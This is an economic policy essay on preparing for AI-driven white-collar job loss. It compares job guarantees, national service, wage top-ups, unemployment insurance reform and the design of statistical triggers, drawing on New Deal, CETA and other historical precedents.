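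Wildfire prevention is better suited to people who are reasonably fit. Federal firefighters on the most demanding duty must be able to carry 45 pounds for three miles in 45 minutes, but clearing brush around a house is much less demanding, and most people could learn it quickly. Others could visit homeowners, point out what might catch fire and come back to check. Clearing is seasonal, so a year-round guarantee would need other work for the crews in the wet months.

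California hasn't tried any of this. Steyer finished third in the June primary and conceded, after spending a reported $216 million of his own money (Maxwell, 2026, *Trump-Endorsed Steve Hilton Wins Second Spot For California Governor Behind Becerra*). His defeat is weak evidence about support for the guarantee, because voters were also judging a billionaire who wanted single-payer health care, and business groups spent tens of millions of dollars opposing him.

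### National service for people in their twenties

Sperling and Waldman make a narrower proposal. They would expand national service for people in their twenties now and prepare to enlarge it quickly if entry-level jobs keep disappearing. AmeriCorps and its sister programmes offer about 75,000 places a year in work such as disaster relief, conservation and tutoring. Carnegie Corporation of New York quotes a lower estimate of around 65,000 full-time service years. Either figure is under 0.2 percent of the number of Americans in their twenties. Carnegie also reports that proposed federal cuts would have removed at least 30,000 positions.

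The national service proposal is meant to solve what Sperling and Waldman call an employment "Catch-22". Young workers need experience and judgment to be harder to replace with AI, but they can't get either if nobody hires them. Service would give them practice solving problems, working in a team and dealing with the public. During the Covid pandemic, some cities hired young people without degrees as contact tracers, then added other health tasks until the jobs began to lead to health careers.

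This should help with general skills, but much less with the judgment a particular profession requires. A graduate who spends a year rebuilding homes after a flood won't learn to spot suspicious accounts. Some placements could teach both, such as auditing a charity's books under a retired accountant. Anthropic recently launched a pilot that places young people with little work experience in nonprofits, where they use AI to help the organisations do more.

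Low pay is the programme's obvious weakness. Oamek (2022), in *Biden Should Invest in Communities, Not More Community Service*, objected that AmeriCorps paid less than the minimum wage for anti-poverty work while a million public jobs were unfilled. Squadron, in *A First Job Guarantee*, proposes a year of public service at $25 an hour for anyone between 18 and 25, plus a $10,000 investment bond for those who stay in the state until they are 35. Each place would cost $65,000 a year, including his 25 percent allowance for benefits but excluding administration and the bond. This would be a real guarantee, but it would last only one year, and anyone who finished while firms still weren't hiring would be out of work again.

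### When a useful task stops being useful

A task that passes the test in 2026 may fail a few years later because the price of doing it by machine falls. If that price is *p* now and falls by a fraction *f* each year, it reaches the break-even value *b* after

ln(*p* / *b*) / ln(1 / (1 − *f*))

years. Take a job driving patients to hospital appointments. Suppose self-driving taxis would charge $60,000 for a year's worth of her trips, and their price falls 20 percent a year. With *b* at $15,600, the driving alone stops justifying the job after about six years. If the price halves every year, it does so in less than two. Better robots could do the same to care and brush clearing, probably later because those jobs require handling frail people or rough ground.

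A job can continue after its main task is automated if the worker also does something else that people want. Democracy Journal reports that Singapore plans to introduce driverless buses and have existing drivers and new workers help load luggage, assist elderly passengers or lead tours. The driver who takes the patient to the hospital could likewise walk her to the ward and wait with her. But officials would have to value that help separately from the ride.

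How long a task is likely to last also limits how much training makes sense. A month's course is easy to justify for driving work expected to last six years, but a four-year apprenticeship for a task with the same outlook would leave only two years of skilled work. Officials could repeat the test every year, stop sending new people to tasks that are close to failing it, and start retraining those already there.

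### White-collar work under the New Deal

The WPA's white-collar projects are the best precedent for giving professionals public work. Before the WPA, local relief schemes often sent salesmen, reporters and musicians to improve roads, and typists and librarians to sewing rooms. The WPA tried to use people's training instead. Its service projects provided about a quarter of its jobs in the first five years, though many of those jobs were in sewing and school lunches. Research and records projects employed most of the office workers and salespeople.

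One of them, the Historical Records Survey, employed more than 10,000 people over its life to find and list documents in local archives. Its workers surveyed more than 3,000 counties and published about 628 volumes, but much of the unpublished material stayed in boxes. They also indexed several American censuses by the sound of people's surnames. Archivists and genealogists still use the Survey's records, so somebody would have missed them if they had never been made, but that would have been hard to prove in 1936.

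The Mathematical Tables Project in New York is even more relevant to AI, because its workers did by hand what computers later did. From 1938 it produced tables of logarithms and other functions that engineers and scientists needed. At its peak it had about 450 staff. Gertrude Blanch, who led the mathematical work, had a doctorate but had been keeping books for a hat shop. NIST's *Prehistory* describes how she split each calculation into steps so simple that most workers only had to add. Many didn't understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive and negative numbers in different colours.

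The tables were remarkably accurate, and the staff later calculated navigation charts and ballistics for the military. But part of the labour was make-work. According to NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*, most workers used pencil and paper, although desk calculators were fairly common, because the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible. A project can therefore produce useful work while employing more people than it needs.

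The work itself didn't last. IBM began selling an electronic computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all such calculation, The Christian Science Monitor reports. The project's most lasting contribution was probably the people it trained, who later edited and wrote much of the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a standard reference for decades.

Even successful projects carried a stigma. MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, by the historian David Alan Grier, explains that no successful mathematician would lead the project, because WPA jobs had "the taint of failure". One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that the poor can't be scientists, because mathematicians are successful and the poor are not. He wanted to spend the money on fellowships, which Grier says might have supported 30 students instead of the families of 450 workers. Displaced professionals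 could face the same contempt.

Critics also called many white-collar projects make-work. In April 1935 New York newspapers reported that relief money had paid for lessons in ballet, shadow puppetry and "boondoggling", or making small crafts from scraps. Klein (2015), in *Where did the word “boondoggle” come from?*, attributes the lessons to the WPA, which Roosevelt did not set up until May. Unemployed teachers had received two hours of instruction in boondoggling so that they could run activities for children in poor neighbourhoods. That purpose sounds more reasonable than the headline suggested, but the word stuck, and the *New York Sun* later ran a column on "today's boondoggle", according to PBS.

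Some projects were harder to defend. *Dole Waste Revelations in New York*, a press report from June 1935, mocked a professor whose staff of 200 had spent a year making maps of ancient migrations and the "modern distribution of cranial shapes". A sponsor who had to pay a fifth of the cost would probably have asked whether anyone wanted the maps.

White-collar workers in professional and semi-professional grades were also the slowest to leave the WPA until war created jobs for them. If office work collapsed permanently, there might be no such exit. But the agency had another way to move people on, its "demonstration policy". It would help a town open a nursery school, for example, and expect the town to pay more each year and eventually take it over. When the WPA closed, many people on research and records projects got regular jobs with the projects' sponsors. A modern guarantee could use the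 same approach for legal advice or tutoring services that proved popular.

### What to pay a former professional

If the accountant took a full-time guaranteed job at $25 an hour, her household's income, including her husband's $30,000, would fall from $110,000 to $82,000. A government could pay everyone this flat wage, guarantee only part-time work, or add a temporary payment for people who have lost a much higher salary. Suppose the temporary payment covers half the gap between her old and new wages in the first year and a quarter in the second:

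| | Her income | Household income before tax | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old job | $80,000 | $110,000 | None |
| Flat wage, full-time | $52,000 | $82,000 | $78,000 |
| Flat wage, half-time | $26,000 | $56,000 | $39,000 |
| Full-time with top-up, year 1 | $66,000 | $96,000 | $92,000 |
| Full-time with top-up, year 2 | $59,000 | $89,000 | $85,000 |
| Full-time, year 3 onwards | $52,000 | $82,000 | $78,000 |

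The flat wage is the simplest and fairest option. A former accountant and a former shop assistant get the same pay for the same work. But on that wage, the accountant may have to sell her house before she has had time to find a better job.

Newman (2021), in *Reset Labor Markets With a Local Half-Time Job Guarantee*, favours 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, partly because a state or city could afford it. A single parent with three children would earn about $15,000 and receive up to another $26,000 in tax credits and food aid. Those credits shrink as pay rises, so working full-time would add less than one might expect. But Newman's figures relied on a temporary expansion of the child tax credit, and his argument mostly doesn't apply to the accountant, because her husband's wages already disqualify the household from most of this support. Half-time work suits her better if she has another use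 for her time. If she kept private clients for ten hours a week at $20 an hour, the household would have $66,400.

The top-up works like the wage insurance described earlier. It gives her time to adjust but treats workers unequally, since in the first year she gets $14,000 more than the former shop assistant beside her. Funding it from workers' own earlier contributions would help, especially if the insurance fund paid it separately from the job. So would a cap, since without one the biggest payments go to people who had the most chance to save.

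A government could instead set pay by the task. The WPA paid different amounts for different skills and places, averaging $54.33 a month over its life, and its final report recommended paying public workers the customary wage for the work. A former lawyer, or anyone else qualified to do both jobs, would then earn more for representing tenants than for clearing brush. But AI may have pushed the customary wage for legal work below $25 an hour. If so, officials would have to decide what the work was worth without a market wage to use as a guide.

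The best compromise is probably a flat wage for every guaranteed job, with a capped top-up that ends after two years. Better-paid posts could exist alongside these jobs for work that needs scarce skills, as long as anyone in the programme could apply.

### When funded workers replace regular staff

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA) shows how a jobs programme can pay for work that would have happened anyway. Under the act, the federal government paid local governments to hire unemployed people, and in 1978 it funded roughly 750,000 public jobs. Some cities used the money for posts they would otherwise have funded themselves. Others laid off regular staff and rehired them with federal money.

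It is still unclear how often funded jobs replaced regular ones. In 1977 the economists George Johnson and James Tomola estimated that the share that did so eventually approached 100 percent. A Brookings team led by Richard Nathan, which had observers follow individual local governments, estimated it at under a fifth.

Estimates of how many regular staff funded workers replace can differ widely because nobody can observe what an employer would have done without the programme. For example, a city with 1,000 regular staff might receive 100 funded workers and have 940 regular staff a year later. If it would otherwise have kept all 1,000, the funded workers replaced 60 people. If falling tax revenue would have forced it down to 940 anyway, they replaced nobody and the programme saved services. Researchers have to infer what the city would have done from past trends or similar cities.

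In 1978 Congress lowered the wages, limited how long people could stay and reserved more of the jobs for poor people who had been out of work for a long time. The changes made participants less useful as substitutes for regular staff, but also made skilled work harder to do. Congress ended the public jobs in 1981.

Displaced professionals would make towns more likely to replace regular staff with guaranteed workers, because they can do skilled work without the town paying them. A former accountant can take over from the town's bookkeeper in a week. Tcherneva's plan to have guaranteed workers help staff clinics, nursing homes and childcare centres would create many similar temptations. Sperling wants a "maintenance of effort" rule, which would require states and cities to show that the money creates additional jobs. The rule could compare each town's regular payroll with that of similar towns,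 since a payroll can shrink for other reasons.

Officials should investigate when a town leaves vacancies open while funded workers do the same duties, or when it stops replacing people who retire. If a task proves permanent, the town should have to make it a regular job with regular pay after a year or two.

### When the job depends on the mayor

Hungary's public works programme shows the risk of letting local politicians control the jobs. Mayors had a large say in who got a place, and people who refused one could lose their benefits. The work paid less than the minimum wage. At its peak in 2016, under Viktor Orbán's government, the programme employed more than 200,000 people.

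The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young found that some mayors and their allies in rural Hungary threatened people with losing these jobs to influence their votes. Because people may be afraid to report such threats, the researchers gave one random group a list of campaign practices and asked only how many they had experienced. Another group got the same list with the threat added. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people who had been threatened.

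Americans made similar accusations about the WPA during the 1938 elections. Congress responded with the Hatch Act of 1939, which banned officials from using relief jobs to buy votes or punish voters. Congress also closed the WPA's theatre project that year, after critics accused the project of employing Communists. Professionals may be especially exposed to political pressure. A lawyer on a guaranteed wage might represent tenants against the city that runs her programme, or a researcher might find that the mayor's favourite project doesn't work.

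A town should therefore not be able to decide alone who gets a job or keeps it. Applicants could get places in the order they apply, and they could have the right to move to another employer and to appeal to someone outside the town. The option of taking cash instead would protect them further, because a mayor couldn't threaten to leave them with nothing. An outside auditor could check whether places increase before elections, whether dismissals rise after them, and whether people who complain lose their jobs more often than others.

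## Preparing in advance: what to build and when to switch it on

Finding useful tasks, training supervisors and stopping mayors from abusing the jobs all take time, and a government may have little of it if white-collar pay falls quickly. The government could do some of this work now. But starting the programme too early can do harm, so the government has to decide in advance under what conditions to start the programme.

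### What to build before anyone needs it

Whether the government later chooses cash or jobs, it needs current records of who has lost pay, a way to confirm people's identities and send them money, and the legal power to raise revenue. Anthropic also proposes a small government unit that would track AI in each sector of the economy, test whether benefit systems could cope, and warn when a policy should start. Legislation for better data may be the easiest part to pass. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that senators from both parties are pushing for better data.

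A job guarantee also needs a list of approved projects, organisations ready to host them and people ready to supervise. None of this would help a government that chose a basic income. A small live programme goes beyond these preparations by employing people now.

These are rough estimates for the United States:

| | Cost | Lead time | How easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, identity checks, payments and tax powers | $2 billion to build, then $200 million a year | Two to five years | Little need to, since other programmes can use them |
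| Projects, hosts and supervisors for 500,000 jobs | $200 million a year | One to two years | Easy, because nobody depends on them yet |
| A live programme with 20,000 jobs | $1.56 billion a year | About a year | Hard, once people and towns rely on it |

In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to repair unemployment insurance systems, though it later took back half. That was a poor saving, because the Government Accountability Office estimated fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion, and better identity checks could have paid for themselves many times over.

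For 500,000 jobs, the government would need about 33,000 supervisors, one for every 15 workers. Training them and paying them a small retainer might cost $3,000 each, or $100 million a year. Checking 10,000 projects of 50 workers each would cost another $100 million a year, at $10,000 per project. The jobs themselves would cost $39 billion a year at $78,000 each, so keeping the program ready would cost about 0.5% as much as running it.

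A live programme could start with the long-term unemployed. Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, reports on a September bill from Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland that would create paid temporary jobs for this group of about two million people. The 20,000 jobs in the table would employ 1 percent of them.

Private money could pay for some of the early testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $150 million to the company's fellowship for people early in their careers and $200 million to research, including large trials of public policies. The research money would cover a little under half of the $450 million trial comparing jobs with cash described earlier.

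### How fast past programmes started

Governments have sometimes put millions of people on a payroll within weeks, but they did it by building on something they already had.

| Programme | What already existed | How fast it grew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Works Administration, United States, 1933 | Relief offices with their own work projects; a federal system for paying veterans | Over 800,000 workers in two weeks, 4.26 million in ten | Hasty projects; it closed within five months |
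| Jefes y Jefas, Argentina, 2002 | An earlier public works programme, town offices and social security records | About two million participants within a year | Many who took part were not eligible, and many who were eligible got nothing |
| Short-time work, Germany, 2020 | A permanent law, a national employment agency and a reserve of about €26 billion | About six million workers by April | Employers had to pay wages first and claim the money back |
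| Unemployment insurance, United States, 2020 | Separate state systems, many of them old | Regular claims rose from under 2 million to about 23 million in two months | Long delays, fraud and crude payments |

President Roosevelt created the Civil Works Administration on 9 November 1933 to get people through the winter. By mid-January it employed about four million people, more than the WPA later did at any one time. But about half of them came straight from existing relief projects, so the agency found new work for roughly two million. Most of that work was on roads, schools and parks, where a foreman could put a large crew to work with shovels. White-collar jobs need more preparation, because a former lawyer representing tenants needs a caseload, an office and someone to check her work.

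Argentina's programme paid 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of household with children, usually for 20 hours a week of work or training. The World Bank economists Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found that as many participants would otherwise have been outside the labour force as unemployed. A government that plans a guarantee from unemployment figures alone could therefore need about twice as many places as it expected.

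Germany was fast because nobody needed a new employer. Under short-time work, a firm cuts its staff's hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay. This works well when the firm will need the same people again in six months. If AI has taken over their work for good, short-time work keeps them waiting for jobs that won't come back.

In March 2020, the US Congress wanted to raise unemployment benefits, but many states' computers couldn't calculate benefits as a percentage of each person's old wage. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Applications also overwhelmed state websites and procedures, according to the Century Foundation. A new benefit for self-employed people took even longer because states had no records of their earnings.

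### Four plans for an uncertain future

In *Resilient by Design*, Ioana Marinescu (2025) proposes two programmes because nobody knows how AI will affect jobs. AI Adjustment Insurance would give people who lose their jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash from a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy and stayed scarce.

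She wants both passed into law before the damage is visible. She told the newsletter Empiricrafting that legislation takes a long time and that insurance should let people feel covered before anything happens to them. She doesn't think a massive net loss of jobs is the most likely outcome. The dividend would be useful if she is wrong, because most American support for working-age adults, even food stamps in many cases, depends on having a job or looking for one.

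As with Steyer's guarantee, the weak point is deciding who lost a job because of AI. Marinescu suggests it might be enough to show that the worker's occupation is exposed to AI and that the employer recently bought AI software, and she accepts that officials would make mistakes. Her model is federal aid for workers displaced by trade, which had the same problem and a fixed budget that left out most of those workers. Its wage insurance got people back to work sooner, and the extra tax they paid covered the cost. But Anthropic notes that trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, and one of the podcast's hosts objected that if millions of people had wage insurance, they would compete for the same openings.

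Anthropic sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it would offer wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that retrain their staff, and give people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. The accounts have to start early because money takes about ten years to double, even at 7 percent a year. At around 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would lengthen unemployment benefits and pay for basic needs once they run out, with more for people who take up work such as elder care. Although it sells AI that can replace workers, it would also support rules that slow the pace at which firms replace them.

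Anthropic's last scenario begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". That could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933, so the phrase is too vague to use as a trigger. Benefits would move towards the same amount for everyone, and a basic income would become one of several options. Anthropic expects some earlier measures to be phased out then, because they could strengthen the link between income and employment just when society needs to loosen it. Leicht and Ball's gateway would instead tie more income to jobs as things got worse. But Anthropic also favours much more public spending on care and other work with people, partly to keep paid work available for those who want it.

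Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an AI Dividend in April while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a memo describing the dividend as an insurance policy, with direct payments that start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". According to Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, the payments would begin after a sustained fall in labour force participation, falling pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. A tax on AI use and public stakes in AI firms would pay for them.

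Bores wants these triggers to replace political discretion, but politicians will still have plenty of it until "sustained" and "rapid" are defined with numbers. Funding also has to start before the trigger is met. He told Semafor that the time to act is now, before a few companies have captured the value. That is a good argument for buying shares early, when they are cheaper, but the government would then own risky assets for years before knowing whether it needed them.

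Senator Ron Wyden's plan comes closest to being ready for use. *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) presents a draft bill that would lengthen unemployment benefits in downturns, create an allowance for jobseekers who don't qualify for them, and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI. The draft builds on a 2025 bill, and *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Senator Bennet's office, 2025) gives that bill's exact thresholds. People would get 13 extra weeks of benefits once unemployment averaged 5.5 percent over three months, 26 at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. The extra 13 weeks would also start if the national rate rose half a point above its low of the past year.

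CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* says the new bill would double benefits to 52 weeks. But if the bill works like its predecessor, those 52 weeks would be added to the regular 26, making 78. Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) reports another 26 weeks for people who retrain and support lasting up to two years, which fits the 78-week reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* says the existing programme adds only 13 or 20 weeks.

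The Senate Finance Committee's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also replace 75 percent of a worker's earnings, up to a state cap of at least two thirds of the average wage. In a state where the average is $1,500 a week, the accountant could collect $1,000 a week. A full-time guaranteed job at $25 an hour would pay the same, so even at this higher wage she might not take the job until her benefits ran out, perhaps a year and a half later.

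| Plan | What starts it | What people get first | What happens if jobs don't return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinescu | A layoff due to AI; the dividend starts straight away | Longer benefits, retraining, wage insurance and a small dividend | A larger dividend |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, then a record | Investment accounts, wage insurance and training | A common minimum benefit, perhaps a basic income, and more public work |
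| Bores | Falling participation or pay, or productivity growth without jobs | Direct payments | The payments continue |
| Wyden | Rising unemployment, with the longest benefits at 8.5% | Longer and higher unemployment benefits | Benefits eventually run out |

None of the four would guarantee anyone a job.

### Choosing the trigger

Every plan that relies on the unemployment rate misses people who give up looking for work or take jobs at lower pay. In a group of 1,000 people who are working or looking for work, say 40 are unemployed. Then 50 of the others lose their office jobs to AI. Ten keep looking for work, 20 give up and 20 take jobs at half their old pay. There are now 50 unemployed people out of 980, so the rate has risen from 4 percent to 5.1 percent. That is still below 5.5 percent, although about one worker in 20 has lost an office job.

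The half-point rule would fire if this happened within a few months. If it took three years, the rate would rise by less than 0.4 points a year and neither rule would fire. Triggers designed for recessions respond to a sudden jump, which a slow collapse in white-collar pay might not produce.

Other statistics fill some of the gaps. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job falls when people lose their jobs, even if they stop looking for new ones. Average pay is an unreliable sign of pay cuts because it can rise when firms stop hiring low-paid juniors. It rose in April 2020, when low-paid workers lost their jobs first. Figures for labour's share of national income come out later, and statisticians revise them for years.

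Earnings records would probably work best. The government could count the people aged 25 to 54 whose pay over the past year was at least a quarter below its level two years before, and compare that with the usual number, since some people always cut their hours by choice. In the example, the count would rise by all 50 people. But the count would be delayed, because employers report earnings only every quarter and officials then have to match the records. Unemployment figures come out within about a week of the month's end. A trigger written into law also needs a rule for missing data, because a government shutdown stopped the unemployment survey in October 2025 and the United States has no unemployment rate for that month.

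A threshold also has to balance false alarms against missed collapses. The half-point rule closely follows one that the economist Claudia Sahm devised for detecting recessions. Sahm's rule signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, partly because more people had started looking for work, but none followed. Suppose a collapse begins in one year out of ten, and a trigger fires in 90 percent of those years and in 10 percent of ordinary years. Over a century it would fire 18 times, and nine of those would be false alarms.

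Whether that is good enough depends on what the trigger starts. The government should act if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *C* is the cost of acting on a false one and *B* is the net gain from acting on a real one. If extending benefits needlessly costs $3 billion and doing it in time saves $18 billion, a 14 percent chance is enough. If starting a job guarantee needlessly costs $30 billion, for the same possible saving, the chance has to be above 62 percent. An alarm that is right half the time should therefore extend benefits but not start a guarantee.

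The alarm would be more reliable if it required two statistics to signal a collapse at the same time. If both do so in 75 percent of collapses but only 2 percent of ordinary years, about four alarms in five are real, which is enough to justify starting the guarantee. The alarm would miss a quarter of collapses, at least at first, and longer benefits would have to support people in the meantime.

Switching a programme off is just as easy to get wrong. A rule that compares unemployment with its recent low stops triggering benefits once the rate has been high for a year, because the recent low is then high too. Some states lost extended benefits this way in the early 2010s, when many people were still out of work. A programme meant for a lasting collapse needs a fixed unemployment threshold, such as 5.5 percent. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic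 benchmarks* would also reduce benefits only when unemployment had fallen and the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job had risen by 0.2 percentage points over three months. Without the employment condition, the programme could end because people had given up looking for work and were no longer counted as unemployed.

The same earnings records could help show whether a collapse is temporary, which unemployment figures can't. Officials could identify everyone who lost a large share of their pay and check their earnings two years later. If most still can't earn a living wage, the government has good evidence for the extreme version and a reason to start a job guarantee or a basic income. But that evidence comes at least two years after the first losses, so people will need other support until then.

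### What acting early is worth

A government that waits may have to improvise, as Congress did with the flat $600 and the Paycheck Protection Program. People who go without help may sell their homes or leave their professions for good. Acting early risks holding workers in disappearing jobs and creating lobbies for the money. It also risks committing the government to jobs when cash would have been better, or the reverse.

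A rough calculation shows how much preparation is worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that three million people will need help, that being ready would get it to them six months sooner, and that each month without it does $1,000 of harm to each person. The most the government should pay for being ready is

10% × 3,000,000 × 6 × $1,000 = $1.8 billion a year

This counts only the harm during the delay. If the delay also cost each person $5,000 in later earnings, the limit would rise to $3.3 billion.

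Comparing the $1.8 billion with the live programme's whole $1.56 billion budget is misleading, because cheaper preparations could save most of the six months. Suppose data, payment systems and a reserve of projects and supervisors save four months, and the live programme saves the other two by giving officials practice.

| | Data, payments and reserve | Adding the live programme |
|---|---|---|
| Months saved | 4 | 2 more |
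| Expected benefit a year | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| Cost a year | $600 million | $312 million |
| Harm from starting early | Close to none | $350 million |
| Net gain | $600 million | −$62 million |

The $600 million consists of $200 million a year for building systems ($2 billion spread over ten years), $200 million for upkeep and $200 million for the reserve. The $312 million is the extra cost of providing 20,000 jobs instead of cash, at $15,600 per job. The rest of the programme's budget is pay and benefits, which taxpayers lose but participants gain. The calculation assumes that the work is worth about as much as the time people give up to do it.

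The live programme gains $288 million a year before counting any harm. If 5,000 of the participants would otherwise have moved to something better, and each loses $30,000, the harm is $150 million. If lobbying also has a 2 percent chance each year of locking in the wrong remedy and wasting $10 billion, that adds an expected $200 million. Together, these harms turn the gain into a loss of $62 million. The live programme would then be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a collapse were above about 11 percent, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a percentage point.

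The case for the cheaper preparations is much stronger, because they would be worth more than they cost even if the chance were 6 percent. The case for a live programme depends more on what a government could learn from it. A government may one day have to choose between policies that cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a trial that makes the right choice slightly more likely could easily be worth more than $62 million. The programme should therefore assign places at random, measure the results and have a fixed end date. The end date would also make it harder for a lobby to form, though participants would need to know about it from the start.

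### The case for unemployment insurance first

Several American groups think the government should repair unemployment insurance before building anything new. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for supporting people who lose a job for any reason until they find another, which avoids Marinescu's problem of proving that AI was responsible. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* adds that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take does not justify delay. That argument is strong for unemployment insurance because recessions will come regardless of AI.

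Unemployment insurance needs a lot of repair. In Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13 percent of unemployed people received benefits in 2023, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. A trigger that doubles the length of benefits does nothing for people who don't receive them.

Anthropic cites research finding that longer unemployment benefits did little to reduce job searching in the Great Recession and the pandemic. Marinescu explains in an interview why any such effect matters less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people are competing for ten openings, employers will fill all ten even if some of the 100 send fewer applications. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* describes a draft federal rule that would make claimants search for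 more jobs each week. That might help when openings are plentiful, but in a collapse it would mostly increase the number of applications employers reject.

Unemployment insurance does little for the people AI seems to have hurt first, because a graduate who has never had a job has no earnings to insure. In *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, Monroe (2026) considers how these workers would fare in a downturn or an AI disruption. The 2025 bill proposed a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week, usually for 26 weeks, open to new graduates and the self-employed. That is about $1,080 a month, slightly more than the basic income in the earlier examples, but recipients would have to look for work.

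The other limit is time. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies as well. Insurance pools risks that affect a few people at a time, and it relies on most of them soon paying in again. Wyden's bill has no provision for an accountant who has used up her benefits, retrained and still can't earn a living. Even so, two years of support would last until there was evidence on whether people's pay was coming back.

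Reforming unemployment insurance first also leaves open both a job guarantee and a basic income. When the accountant's benefits run out, the agency already knows who she is, what she used to earn and where to send her money. Congress could let the jobseeker's allowance continue without a time limit or job-search requirement, which would make it a basic income for people without work. Or the agency could offer her a guaranteed job from the list of approved projects. It could also offer her the choice and record which she takes.
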